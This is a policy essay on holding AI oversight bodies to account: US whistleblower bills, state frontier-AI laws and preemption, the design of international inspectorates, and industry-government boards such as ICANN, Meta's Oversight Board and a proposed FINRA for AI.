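With the official watchdogs gone, Congress may have to rely on employees to tell it what is happening. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and no law yet prohibited the dangers he feared.

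The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill that gap. Senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and K&L Gates' *AI in Healthcare Employee Whistleblower and Retaliation Complaints* (2025) names Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu as sponsors of the House version. The bill would stop employers from punishing workers or contractors for reporting:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
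- a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

The worker needs only a reasonable belief that one of these exists, and no employment contract can waive the protection. It covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and certain people inside the company. It does not mention journalists, so someone who warned the public through a newspaper would still be taking a risk.

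Workers who suffer retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, they could sue their employer in federal court and request a jury trial, unless they had caused the delay in bad faith. An engineer fired for telling Congress about a dangerous model, for example, would get her job back if she won, along with twice her lost pay and compensation that includes her legal costs.

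This is the essay's main example of graceful degradation, because a hostile labor secretary could delay a case but not block it. The Asterisk essay acknowledges that the department could issue a hasty rejection before the deadline. The worker could then appeal, but the appeals court would review the department's decision without a jury. Six months is also a long time to live without a salary. But the delay affects only the worker's compensation, since Congress would have had the warning from the start.

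Retaliation is hard to prove even with a willing judge. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and that the company said the two were unconnected. For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill applies the rules of an aviation whistleblower law, under which a worker must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

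The bill would probably not cover the regulator's own staff. It defines an employer as "any person" engaged in commerce who pays for work, and lists companies, partnerships and contractors but no government agencies. The Supreme Court normally reads "person" to exclude the federal government, and people can sue the government for damages only where Congress has clearly allowed it. The bill would, however, protect a private verifier's employees who reported a client's dangerous model.

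Federal staff have their own law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers reports of abuse of authority and of specific dangers to public safety. A scientist at CAISSI who told Congress that a superior had softened a finding could already claim protection under it. But the scientist would have to rely on the Office of Special Counsel to investigate and the Merit Systems Protection Board to decide the case. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the special counsel and a member of the board, which then went several months without enough members to decide cases. Federal employees cannot take a delayed case to a jury. Congress could give them that right by naming federal agencies in the AI bill and allowing lawsuits against those agencies.

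### Three state laws with one template

States can act even if the federal government does not. California enacted a law on frontier models in September 2025, followed by New York in December and Illinois in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that these laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes every major developer.

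Most duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any risks they find in their internal use of models. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that late amendments brought New York's law closer to California's. The law firm Wilson Sonsini finds that Illinois copied most of its law from the other two but added the country's first mandatory outside audits of AI developers.

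| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for ordinary violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million a day |
| Who can seek the penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general |

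Voters in all three states elect the attorney general, so the president cannot dismiss the person who enforces the law. But the maximum penalty, $3 million, is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to follow the main rules. Illinois attorney general Kwame Raoul called the figure "a beginning step", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

Most state attorneys general also lack the staff to judge a frontier model. An essay in *Asterisk* suggests helping them with a federally funded network of technical advisers at the Federal Trade Commission. A month after the essay appeared, *Slaughter* gave the president control of the commission, which makes the commission a poor place for advisers who are supposed to work without the president's support. States could instead hire experts jointly and charge developers for them. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* already requires large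 developers to share the cost of running the state's programme.

### One national rule or several enforcers?

The FRONTIER Act would displace much of this state law. According to a summary by Congresswoman Trahan's office, states could not impose new substantive duties on developers concerning incident reports, audits and verification, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still apply general laws, protect children, regulate how people and companies use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Whistleblower protection is not among the displaced subjects listed, so the whistleblower provisions in the state laws would probably survive.

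The bill would take rule-making away from the states but leave them some enforcement power. State attorneys general who joined the federal scheme could receive audit and incident reports and sue over violations of the federal law. But a federal case would put a state's case on hold, so a US Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could sue it and then fail to pursue the case.

The main argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains one model and releases it nationwide, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone, including people in other states who cannot vote out its legislators. States also lack access to much of the classified evidence about weapons and cyberattacks. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, adds that a patchwork of state rules for other digital technologies has proved costly and confusing. If several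 governments could each block a model, more harmless models would be wrongly blocked. However, current state laws require plans, reports and audits rather than an advance licence for each model.

So far the patchwork of state laws is small. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider the agreement between the two states' laws more important than their differences. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and they would be unlikely to support a third state law that threatened their business. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states have rejected the most demanding bills and passed modest ones close to what companies already do. This similarity may not last, since Illinois has already added audits and the next state need not follow the same template.

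The case for having several enforcers is that others can act when a federal regulator stops. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the bank Capital One, alleging that it had cheated savers of more than $2 billion in interest. The bureau dropped the case in February, after its leadership changed, and New York's attorney general sued the bank over the same accounts in May. An AI company that broke its safety plan might escape enforcement if the president liked the company and no state could act.

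Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law would make it do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asks for a federal minimum that states may exceed. The SAFE AI Act, a rival House bill that Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined on 19 November, would provide one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling". It would require safety plans and incident reports, and create penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors were still seeking advice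 on the text, so the details may change.

The Illinois law contains a possible compromise. If state officials find that a federal standard on incident reports, risk assessment and audits is at least broadly equivalent to their own, a developer can follow the federal standard instead and have only one set of duties. Breaking the federal standard then counts as breaking the Illinois law, so the state attorney general can sue even if federal officials do nothing. If the federal standard later becomes too weak to qualify, the state must update its guidance.

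Congress could put a similar condition in a national law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 generally displaces state rules only on issues where a federal standard is in effect. An AI law modeled on it would leave state duties in force until the Commerce Department had written its own rules, and would let states act again if a later secretary repealed those rules.

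## Holding an international AI body to account

A state attorney general can sue an AI company when federal officials don't act, because both governments have power over the company. An international body has no comparable authority alongside it. If governments created an AI inspectorate by treaty, its members would also be the countries it inspected, and most of the people affected by its decisions would have no say in who ran it.

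### Why it is harder between states

Bovens's chain of delegation is several links longer for an international body. Voters elect a legislature, which supports a government, which sends a diplomat to a council, which appoints a director, who hires the inspectors. A British voter angry about an inspection could at best help to change one government out of nearly 200.

Courts seldom make up for this. Under a 1946 convention, nobody can sue the United Nations in a national court without its consent. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. Haitian victims sued in New York, and in 2016 an American appeals court threw out the case because the UN was immune. Immunity prevents a country from using its own courts to stop an inspection on its territory. But it also leaves injured people with nobody to complain to unless the international body sets up a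 procedure itself.

There is also no world electorate. Grant and Keohane (2004), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, point out that if everyone affected by a decision could help make it, anyone who buys petrol could attend meetings of the oil exporters' group OPEC. They cite a survey of 70 countries in the 1990s in which only 15% of people identified mainly with their continent or the world.

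The members are very unequal too. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in November 2026 that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. Those two countries could do without an AI treaty more easily than it could work without them, so they could demand special rights as a condition of joining.

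### Who is entitled to judge?

Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of accountability. In the delegation model, an institution answers to whoever gave it its power. In the participation model, it answers to the people affected by its decisions. A national election satisfies both models, but internationally, those who grant the power and those affected by its use are different groups. The World Bank answers to the governments that fund it, above all the United States, although its projects mostly affect poor people in other countries. An AI inspectorate would probably answer to the countries that make and own the chips, although everyone would bear the risk if it failed.

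They then list seven mechanisms of accountability that work without a world democracy:

| Mechanism | How it works | Example for an AI inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors discipline subordinates | The director dismisses an inspector who leaks a company's secrets |
| Supervisory | Member states oversee the body | A council of governments questions the director |
| Fiscal | Funders demand reports and can stop paying | A large contributor withholds its share |
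| Legal | Officials justify their conduct under formal rules | A tribunal cancels an unlawful inspection |
| Market | Investors and consumers take their money elsewhere | Little use, because the body sells nothing |
| Peer | Similar organisations judge its work | National testing institutes stop relying on its results |
| Public reputation | Bad publicity damages its standing | Newspapers report a violation it missed |

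Grant and Keohane conclude that bodies such as the World Bank are among the most accountable powers in world politics, because governments fund them and supervise them closely. Critics who call them unaccountable usually mean that they answer to the wrong people. The strongest states are much harder to hold to account, since they face little more than other states' disapproval and damage to their reputation. If an AI inspectorate wrongly accused a company or small country, the accused could not use supervision or funding to hold the inspectorate to account, and would have to rely mainly on legal review and publicity.

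Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, describe rules that could help such outsiders. They argue that much of what international bodies do is ordinary administration, so these bodies should meet standards like those for a national agency: openness, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review. They saw this global administrative law growing in two ways, both of which a UN blacklist later prompted: national authorities extend their own law to decisions made abroad, and international bodies create new review procedures.

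### A blacklist and a dam

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. Governments had to freeze his money. The committee showed him no evidence, and he had no court or tribunal to appeal to. In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union cancelled the EU's freeze on his assets. The judges reviewed only the EU law that carried out the Security Council's decision, not the decision itself, but they held that the EU must tell people why it freezes their property and let a court check the reasons. The EU sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept the freeze. In 2013 he won again because nobody had produced evidence to support the allegations.

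Facing court challenges like Kadi's, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009 to hear requests for removal from the list. Since 2011, a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members of the committee agree to keep it or the dispute goes to the full Council. Before that, one member could keep somebody on the list by objecting. Kadi came off the list in October 2012. But the Ombudsperson covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and governments need not share their intelligence with the office. The Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer resigned as Ombudsperson in 2021, complaining that the office lacked institutional independence.

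A developer whom an AI body had barred from buying chips would be in much the same position as Kadi. Courts in a large market could refuse to enforce the ban until the body gave its reasons. If they did so often, though, a developer that really was dangerous could evade the ban by buying its chips in that market.

The World Bank's Inspection Panel takes complaints directly from people a project may harm. The Bank's board created the panel in 1993 after an outcry over a dam on India's Narmada river. Two or more people can ask its three members to examine whether the Bank broke its own policies. Members serve a single five-year term and can never work for the Bank afterwards, which removes two common reasons to be lenient with it. The panel needs the board's approval to investigate, and it cannot stop a loan or award compensation.

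The first case before the World Bank's Inspection Panel concerned a dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995 after the panel criticised its preparations. In 2000 the panel criticised a plan to resettle poor farmers in China on land that Tibetans and Mongolians used. China gave up the loan and said it would pay for the work itself. The panel had held the Bank to account, but it had no power over the government. An AI complaints panel would have the same limit if a country could carry on outside the treaty.

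### Inspectors who depend on governments

Proposals for an international AI inspectorate most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. All its members meet once a year in a General Conference, which elects 22 of the 35 members of the Board of Governors. The outgoing board designates the other 13, mostly from countries with advanced nuclear industries. The board supervises the inspections and appoints the director general for four years, with the conference's approval. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but only the Council can impose binding sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

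Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system strong on accountability but strained in its ability to correct violations. The ratings are one author's judgement, but Iran's case supports them. An exile group exposed a secret Iranian enrichment site in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. An AI developer could train several generations of models in those four years. The board found Iran in breach again in June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Countries can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

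The head of an international body can lose the job for displeasing a powerful member state. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents about Iraq buying uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States opposed his next term but gave up in 2005 because too few other governments supported it. José Bustani, who ran the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, also clashed with the United States, in his case over inspections. In April 2002 member states voted by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss him three years before his term ended. Kingsbury and colleagues note that an international administrative tribunal upheld parts of his complaint in 2003. It awarded him money, but the organisation already had a new head. A treaty creating an AI inspectorate could list the permitted grounds for dismissal and keep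 the director in office until a tribunal had ruled on whether they were met.

### The court that ran out of judges

A tribunal can protect a director only if it has members. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes between countries, had seven seats and needed three people for each case. Filling a seat required consensus, so any member government could block an appointment. The United States, which complained that the judges went beyond the treaties and missed their deadlines, blocked one reappointment in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. By December 2019 the body had one member left, and a year later it had none.

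A country that loses a trade case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal. The European Union and others set up a substitute arbitration system in 2020, but it binds only those who join. Some of the American complaints had merit, and Washington was using a power that the rules gave it. But the rules should not have let one dissatisfied member stop the whole court. To prevent this, judges on an AI tribunal could stay in office until they are replaced, or the members could fill seats by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails.

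### What the United Nations has built for AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has far less power than any of these bodies. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The panel publishes one report a year, plus shorter briefs. It cannot examine military AI, and the United Nations says it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

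More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's artificial intelligence panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the secretary-general proposed a list of 40, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against. Ukraine abstained because it thought the expert Russia had nominated was too close to Russian state institutions. The assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject that expert alone.

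The panel is at least partly accountable by Bovens's definition. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, report to the assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in 2027. But governments cannot rewrite the findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested winning political support by letting an advisory council amend the text by a two-thirds majority. The climate panel goes further and lets governments approve its summaries line by line. The AI panel is freer to report unwelcome evidence, but governments may find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in.

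Independence from companies is harder to establish. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke reports that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and that the founding resolution set no rules of procedure, so the panel's leaders must both write the rules and apply them. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the July 2026 report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and that the panel had published no declarations of members' interests. They do not allege capture, but they want a standing committee with the power to exclude members from discussions where they have a conflict of interest. This would cost little and address most of the complaint.

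UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026 to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. The next day, speaking about companies, he told the Security Council that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His outline does not settle who would check the evaluators, and he leaves office at the end of December. The United States has already told the UN that it "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, as the Inquirer quotes its delegate.

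### Who makes the rules, inspects, judges and overrules

Private groups have drafted more detailed plans, which differ most in how they divide these four jobs. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, separates rule-making from judging. A treaty would create an International AI Safety Commission to set limits on computing power and monitor compliance, and a separate tribunal would settle disputes. This addresses Montesquieu's worry about rulers who judge cases under their own rules. But the commission would still set the limits and look for violations, and the tribunal could check it only if no single country could block the appointment of judges.

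The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and require owners of more than a handful of advanced chips to keep them in facilities monitored by a new technical body. Member governments could respond to a serious violation with sanctions or, as a last resort, force. They would not have to wait for the Security Council, where the accused might have a veto. But the same governments would decide whether the evidence was good enough to attack a data centre and then carry out the attack.

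Forethought, a research group in Oxford, uses Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American share began at about 61%. Major decisions needed the support of other members holding at least another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States could block these decisions but could not make them alone. From 1973 no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the board could also pass a decision if all but three of its governors agreed, whatever their share of the votes. Forethought thinks the United States would accept an AI project on similar terms more readily than one in which every country had an equal vote. That is plausible, since the United States accepted those terms for satellites. But Intelsat sold telephone and television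 links, and the United States had little to fear from being outvoted on those.

### One inspection under five voting rules

A hypothetical AI inspectorate has five members, whose votes depend on their computing capacity. A has 40 votes, B has 25, C has 15, and D and E have 10 each. Satellite pictures suggest that one of them has built an undeclared data centre, and the members must decide whether to send inspectors.

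| Rule | Who can block alone | Who can send inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, three of five | Nobody | Any three members |
| Weighted votes, more than half | Nobody | A with B or C; A with D and E; or everyone except A |
| Weighted votes, two-thirds | A | A, B and one other; or A, C, D and E |
| Weighted two-thirds, plus vetoes for A and B | A or B | A, B and one other |
| Inspectors go on request unless two-thirds of the votes oppose | Nobody | Any member |

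With equal votes, C, D and E could send inspectors into A's laboratories even if A and B, which have 65% of the computing capacity, objected. A would probably refuse to join on those terms. With a two-thirds weighted vote, A can block an inspection of its own data centre or an ally's, because the other four members have only 60 votes between them. Adding vetoes gives B the same protection. Without a veto, B could not stop the other four, which have 75 votes, from inspecting it.

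Even if the suspect is barred from voting, another member may be able to block an inspection on its behalf. If A cannot vote, 60 votes remain and an inspection needs 40 of them. C, D and E together have only 35, so B can still block the inspection as a favour to A.

The last rule resembles one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection that a member demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. Such a rule makes cheating hard to hide but is easy to misuse. A could demand an inspection of E every month to learn how E trains its models, and the other four could not reach the 67 votes needed to stop it. American intelligence agencies did use the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to spy in the 1990s, and the body that took over the inspections in 1999 employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. An AI treaty could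 let inspections start on request, limit what inspectors may copy or take away, and let a tribunal quickly throw out abusive inspections.

### A world body with nobody outside it

If a country regulates AI badly, companies and scientists can move abroad, and other governments can show that a different policy works. A world body that could stop any model anywhere would leave nowhere to move to and no other policy to compare with its own. The danger would be greater if the body also built AI. *A Narrow Path* proposes an international laboratory alongside its regulatory commission, and whoever gained control of both could hold back everyone else's models while improving their own.

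Defenders of a world body argue that the right to withdraw should restrain its inspectors, because a member that thinks they are corrupt can threaten to leave. But the same right protects a country that wants to build something dangerous. To separate the two cases, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires a year's notice and lets the remaining members act against a former member that pursues a banned system. That closes the loophole but also removes much of the protection, since a country that left over a genuine abuse might still face sanctions or worse. Small countries gain little from the right, because the departure of one with no large data centres would barely affect the inspectorate.

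Dividing the work among several bodies offers more accountability. Since 1991 Argentina and Brazil have run a joint agency through which each country's experts inspect the other's nuclear sites, and the IAEA inspects them as well. A false report would have to get past two sets of inspectors with different employers. For AI, regional inspectorates could check the world body's findings. This check would be weaker if the same two governments funded all of the inspectorates and chose their heads.

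A narrow mandate would probably do most to limit abuse. Rost points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of material, whereas AI testers have nothing so definite to measure. Inspectors who only counted chips and measured how much computing power they used would be more like nuclear inspectors. A second team could repeat the count, and the inspectors would have no say over what people may ask a model. But the mandate would need updating as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. The inspectors would have to inspect smaller data centres or start examining the models, and each change would give them more power over more people.

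The cases so far suggest that powerful members are more likely to abuse power than an international body acting on its own. The United States disabled the trade court and led the campaign to dismiss Bustani. Kadi's case is the main exception, because the Security Council's committee did him serious harm, though that committee was made up of governments. But these bodies were all fairly weak, so they are poor evidence of how one that controlled the world's AI chips would behave.

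A treaty could also guarantee each member country the power to cut off a frontier developer's models within its own borders in an emergency. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes when an interviewer asked whether her country should have such a "kill switch", allAfrica reports. A country could use this power to block a model that the international body had wrongly cleared, but not to restore one that the body had wrongly banned.

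## Boards with members from industry, government and the public

On a mixed board, often called a multi-stakeholder board, industry, government, experts and the public sit together to govern or advise. Governments fill the councils of most international bodies, so companies and citizens can only influence those bodies from outside. Supporters of mixed boards hope that no group will be able to use the board for its own ends, and that people will accept decisions they helped to make.

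These boards differ greatly in power. An advisory board gives opinions that decision-makers may ignore. A standard-setting board writes rules that become binding only when a regulator adopts them or a law or contract requires them. A deciding board can settle a case itself, for example by ordering a company to restore a deleted post.

To judge how independent a board is, it helps to ask who appoints its members, who can remove them, who funds the board, what it can compel others to do, and who can overturn its decisions. A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, members whom nobody can dismiss will still be careful not to upset a company that provides all of the board's funding.

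### ICANN after 2016

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. Until October 2016 it did part of this work under a contract that the US Department of Commerce could have awarded to another organization. When the contract ended, ICANN's users needed another way to restrain its board.

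Five groups can together reject ICANN's budget or remove its directors. They represent network operators, managers of country domains, other domain businesses and users, individual internet users, and governments. Four of the five must agree to dismiss the whole board. People harmed by ICANN breaking its own bylaws can also take it to a panel of arbitrators, whose rulings now bind it.

Challenging an ICANN decision can be slow. In 2019 ICANN dropped the price cap on .org addresses, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, complained in February 2020. In December 2022 a panel found that ICANN had broken its rules on openness, but the ruling did not itself restore the cap.

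Outside pressure worked faster when a private equity firm tried to buy the organisation that runs .org for $1.135 billion. Non-profit groups protested for months while ICANN's board postponed its decision on the sale. In April 2020, California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, urged the board to reject the sale, and it did so two weeks later.

ICANN also has a source of power over companies that an AI board would lack. A domain registry that left ICANN's system would lose its place in the internet's main directory, but an AI developer can release a model without any board's permission unless the law or its customers require it.

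### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to rule on which posts Facebook and Instagram should remove or restore. None of its members represent companies or governments, so it is not fully mixed, but AI companies could set up similar boards without waiting for a law. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay by a founding board member, explains that Meta chose many of the first members but the board now recruits its own. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board.

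Meta must obey the Oversight Board's ruling on a particular post, but it may reject the board's advice about its policies. In 2023 the board decided more than 50 cases, out of almost 400,000 appeals, and overturned Meta's original decision in about nine out of ten. The board picks difficult cases, so this rate is a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong. By mid-2024 Meta had fully or partly carried out 75 of the board's 266 recommendations, or 28%, and reported progress on another 81. Counting those as successes raises the figure to 59%.

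Meta has obeyed the Oversight Board's rulings on posts but has not followed some of its more important advice. In 2023 the board ruled that Meta should take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board could only criticise the changes afterwards.

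The founding member defends the board as a working example, partly because it publishes an assessment of how Meta responds to each recommendation, but also concedes that a body that only reacts to individual cases is too slow for AI. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post in minutes, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### The EU's forum and scientific panel

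The EU's AI Act created two advisory bodies, an advisory forum and a scientific panel. The forum has members from large and small companies, civil society, universities, EU agencies and standards organisations. It meets at least twice a year, advises the European Commission and national governments, and publishes an annual report. The scientific panel has up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers.

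The panel has the stronger position. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from the developer. The Commission then decides whether to investigate.

The Commission appoints the members of both bodies, and both exist partly to advise its AI Office. An expert who hopes for another term may hesitate to embarrass the Commission. If the Commission had to answer each alert publicly by a deadline, as American transport officials must answer accident investigators, alerts would be harder to ignore, and the panel would still have no power over developers.

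### Gadinis's board and the history of accounting

Gadinis proposes a private standards board instead of a federal AI agency. The board would build on companies' existing procedures, such as Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses of AI, which has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. He argues that outsiders have no reason to trust these procedures until independent auditors check them against a written standard.

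Gadinis takes accounting as his model. In 1973 professional bodies of accountants set up an international standards committee in London, which he describes as a club for its first quarter of a century. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the International Accounting Standards Board replaced the committee. Most of the board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation whose trustees appointed them. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

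The members no longer depended on particular firms, but the foundation still had to raise money from companies and accounting firms. In 2001, after the trustees had asked the energy company Enron for a donation, Enron wanted to know whether donating would give it access to them.

Governments were a greater danger. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European officials threatened to write their own exemption unless the board let banks stop valuing some assets at market prices. The board agreed within days and skipped its usual public consultation. Deutsche Bank used the change to avoid about €845 million of losses that quarter.

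A few months later, public authorities gained a formal role through a monitoring board that included the SEC and the European Commission. They approve the trustees, who then appoint the people who write the standards. Their veto is therefore less direct than Gadinis suggests when he says they took a veto over who sits on the standards board "and nothing else". They can also question the trustees about funding and raise concerns, but they cannot rewrite a standard. A similar arrangement for AI would give elected governments some say over the board without letting a minister edit a test that a favoured company had failed. It would not stop a government from threatening to abandon the standards, as European officials did in 2008.

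AI standard-setters also have less established practice to draw on than accounting standard-setters, who had centuries of bookkeeping. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find "significant ambiguity" about what to standardise, when, and who should do it. A board could begin with procedures, such as who must approve a release and which incidents a company must record, but a developer could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model.

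### A FINRA for AI

Another plan would let a private body enforce rules as well as write them. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which disciplines American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for a similar AI body that would report to the SEC. Gadinis, writing two months later, describes it as reporting to a Treasury official.

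Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just published his own version, in which industry would pay for independent technical experts to review models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed design. Frontier developers would have to join the body, and would elect the industry's governors together instead of getting a seat each. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Only the board could remove a governor. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so that no developer could threaten to withhold funding. The supervising agency would have to approve every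 rule, and could write its own if the body failed to produce one by a deadline.

Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win majorities among both the industry governors and the independent ones. This rule should select governors whom companies respect, but it also lets companies block a critic they fear.

A narrow majority of independent governors is also fragile. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If two public governors vote with the industry governors, the industry side wins 12 to 10. If three public governors miss a meeting, the industry governors outnumber the rest 10 to 9. Nguyen and colleagues report concern about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time.

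FINRA's large membership gives it a protection that an AI body would lack. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) points out that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, whereas an AI body might begin with a handful. A few AI companies could agree among themselves more easily than thousands of brokers could. The article still supports the plan, provided that the government reviews serious penalties before they take effect and that the body expires after five years unless Congress renews it. Steele (2026) is warier. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, he accepts self-regulation as one part of the system but warns against locking in rules that benefit a few established companies and their investors.

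### Would a private board escape the president?

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a private board has seemed like a way to keep AI oversight outside the president's control. Thomas argues that the president could not dismiss the board's members, but that depends on who appoints them.

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors, and declared it a private non-profit corporation. The SEC appointed its five members and could dismiss them only for serious misconduct or neglect. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government, because the government had created it and chose its members. The SEC's own commissioners were also thought to be protected from dismissal, which left two layers of protection between the president and the board. By five votes to four, the justices struck down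 the board members' protection for that reason. The board survived, but the SEC could now dismiss its members at will. The SEC removed the chair in June 2021, and the next chair resigned at its request in July 2025, both within months of a change of president.

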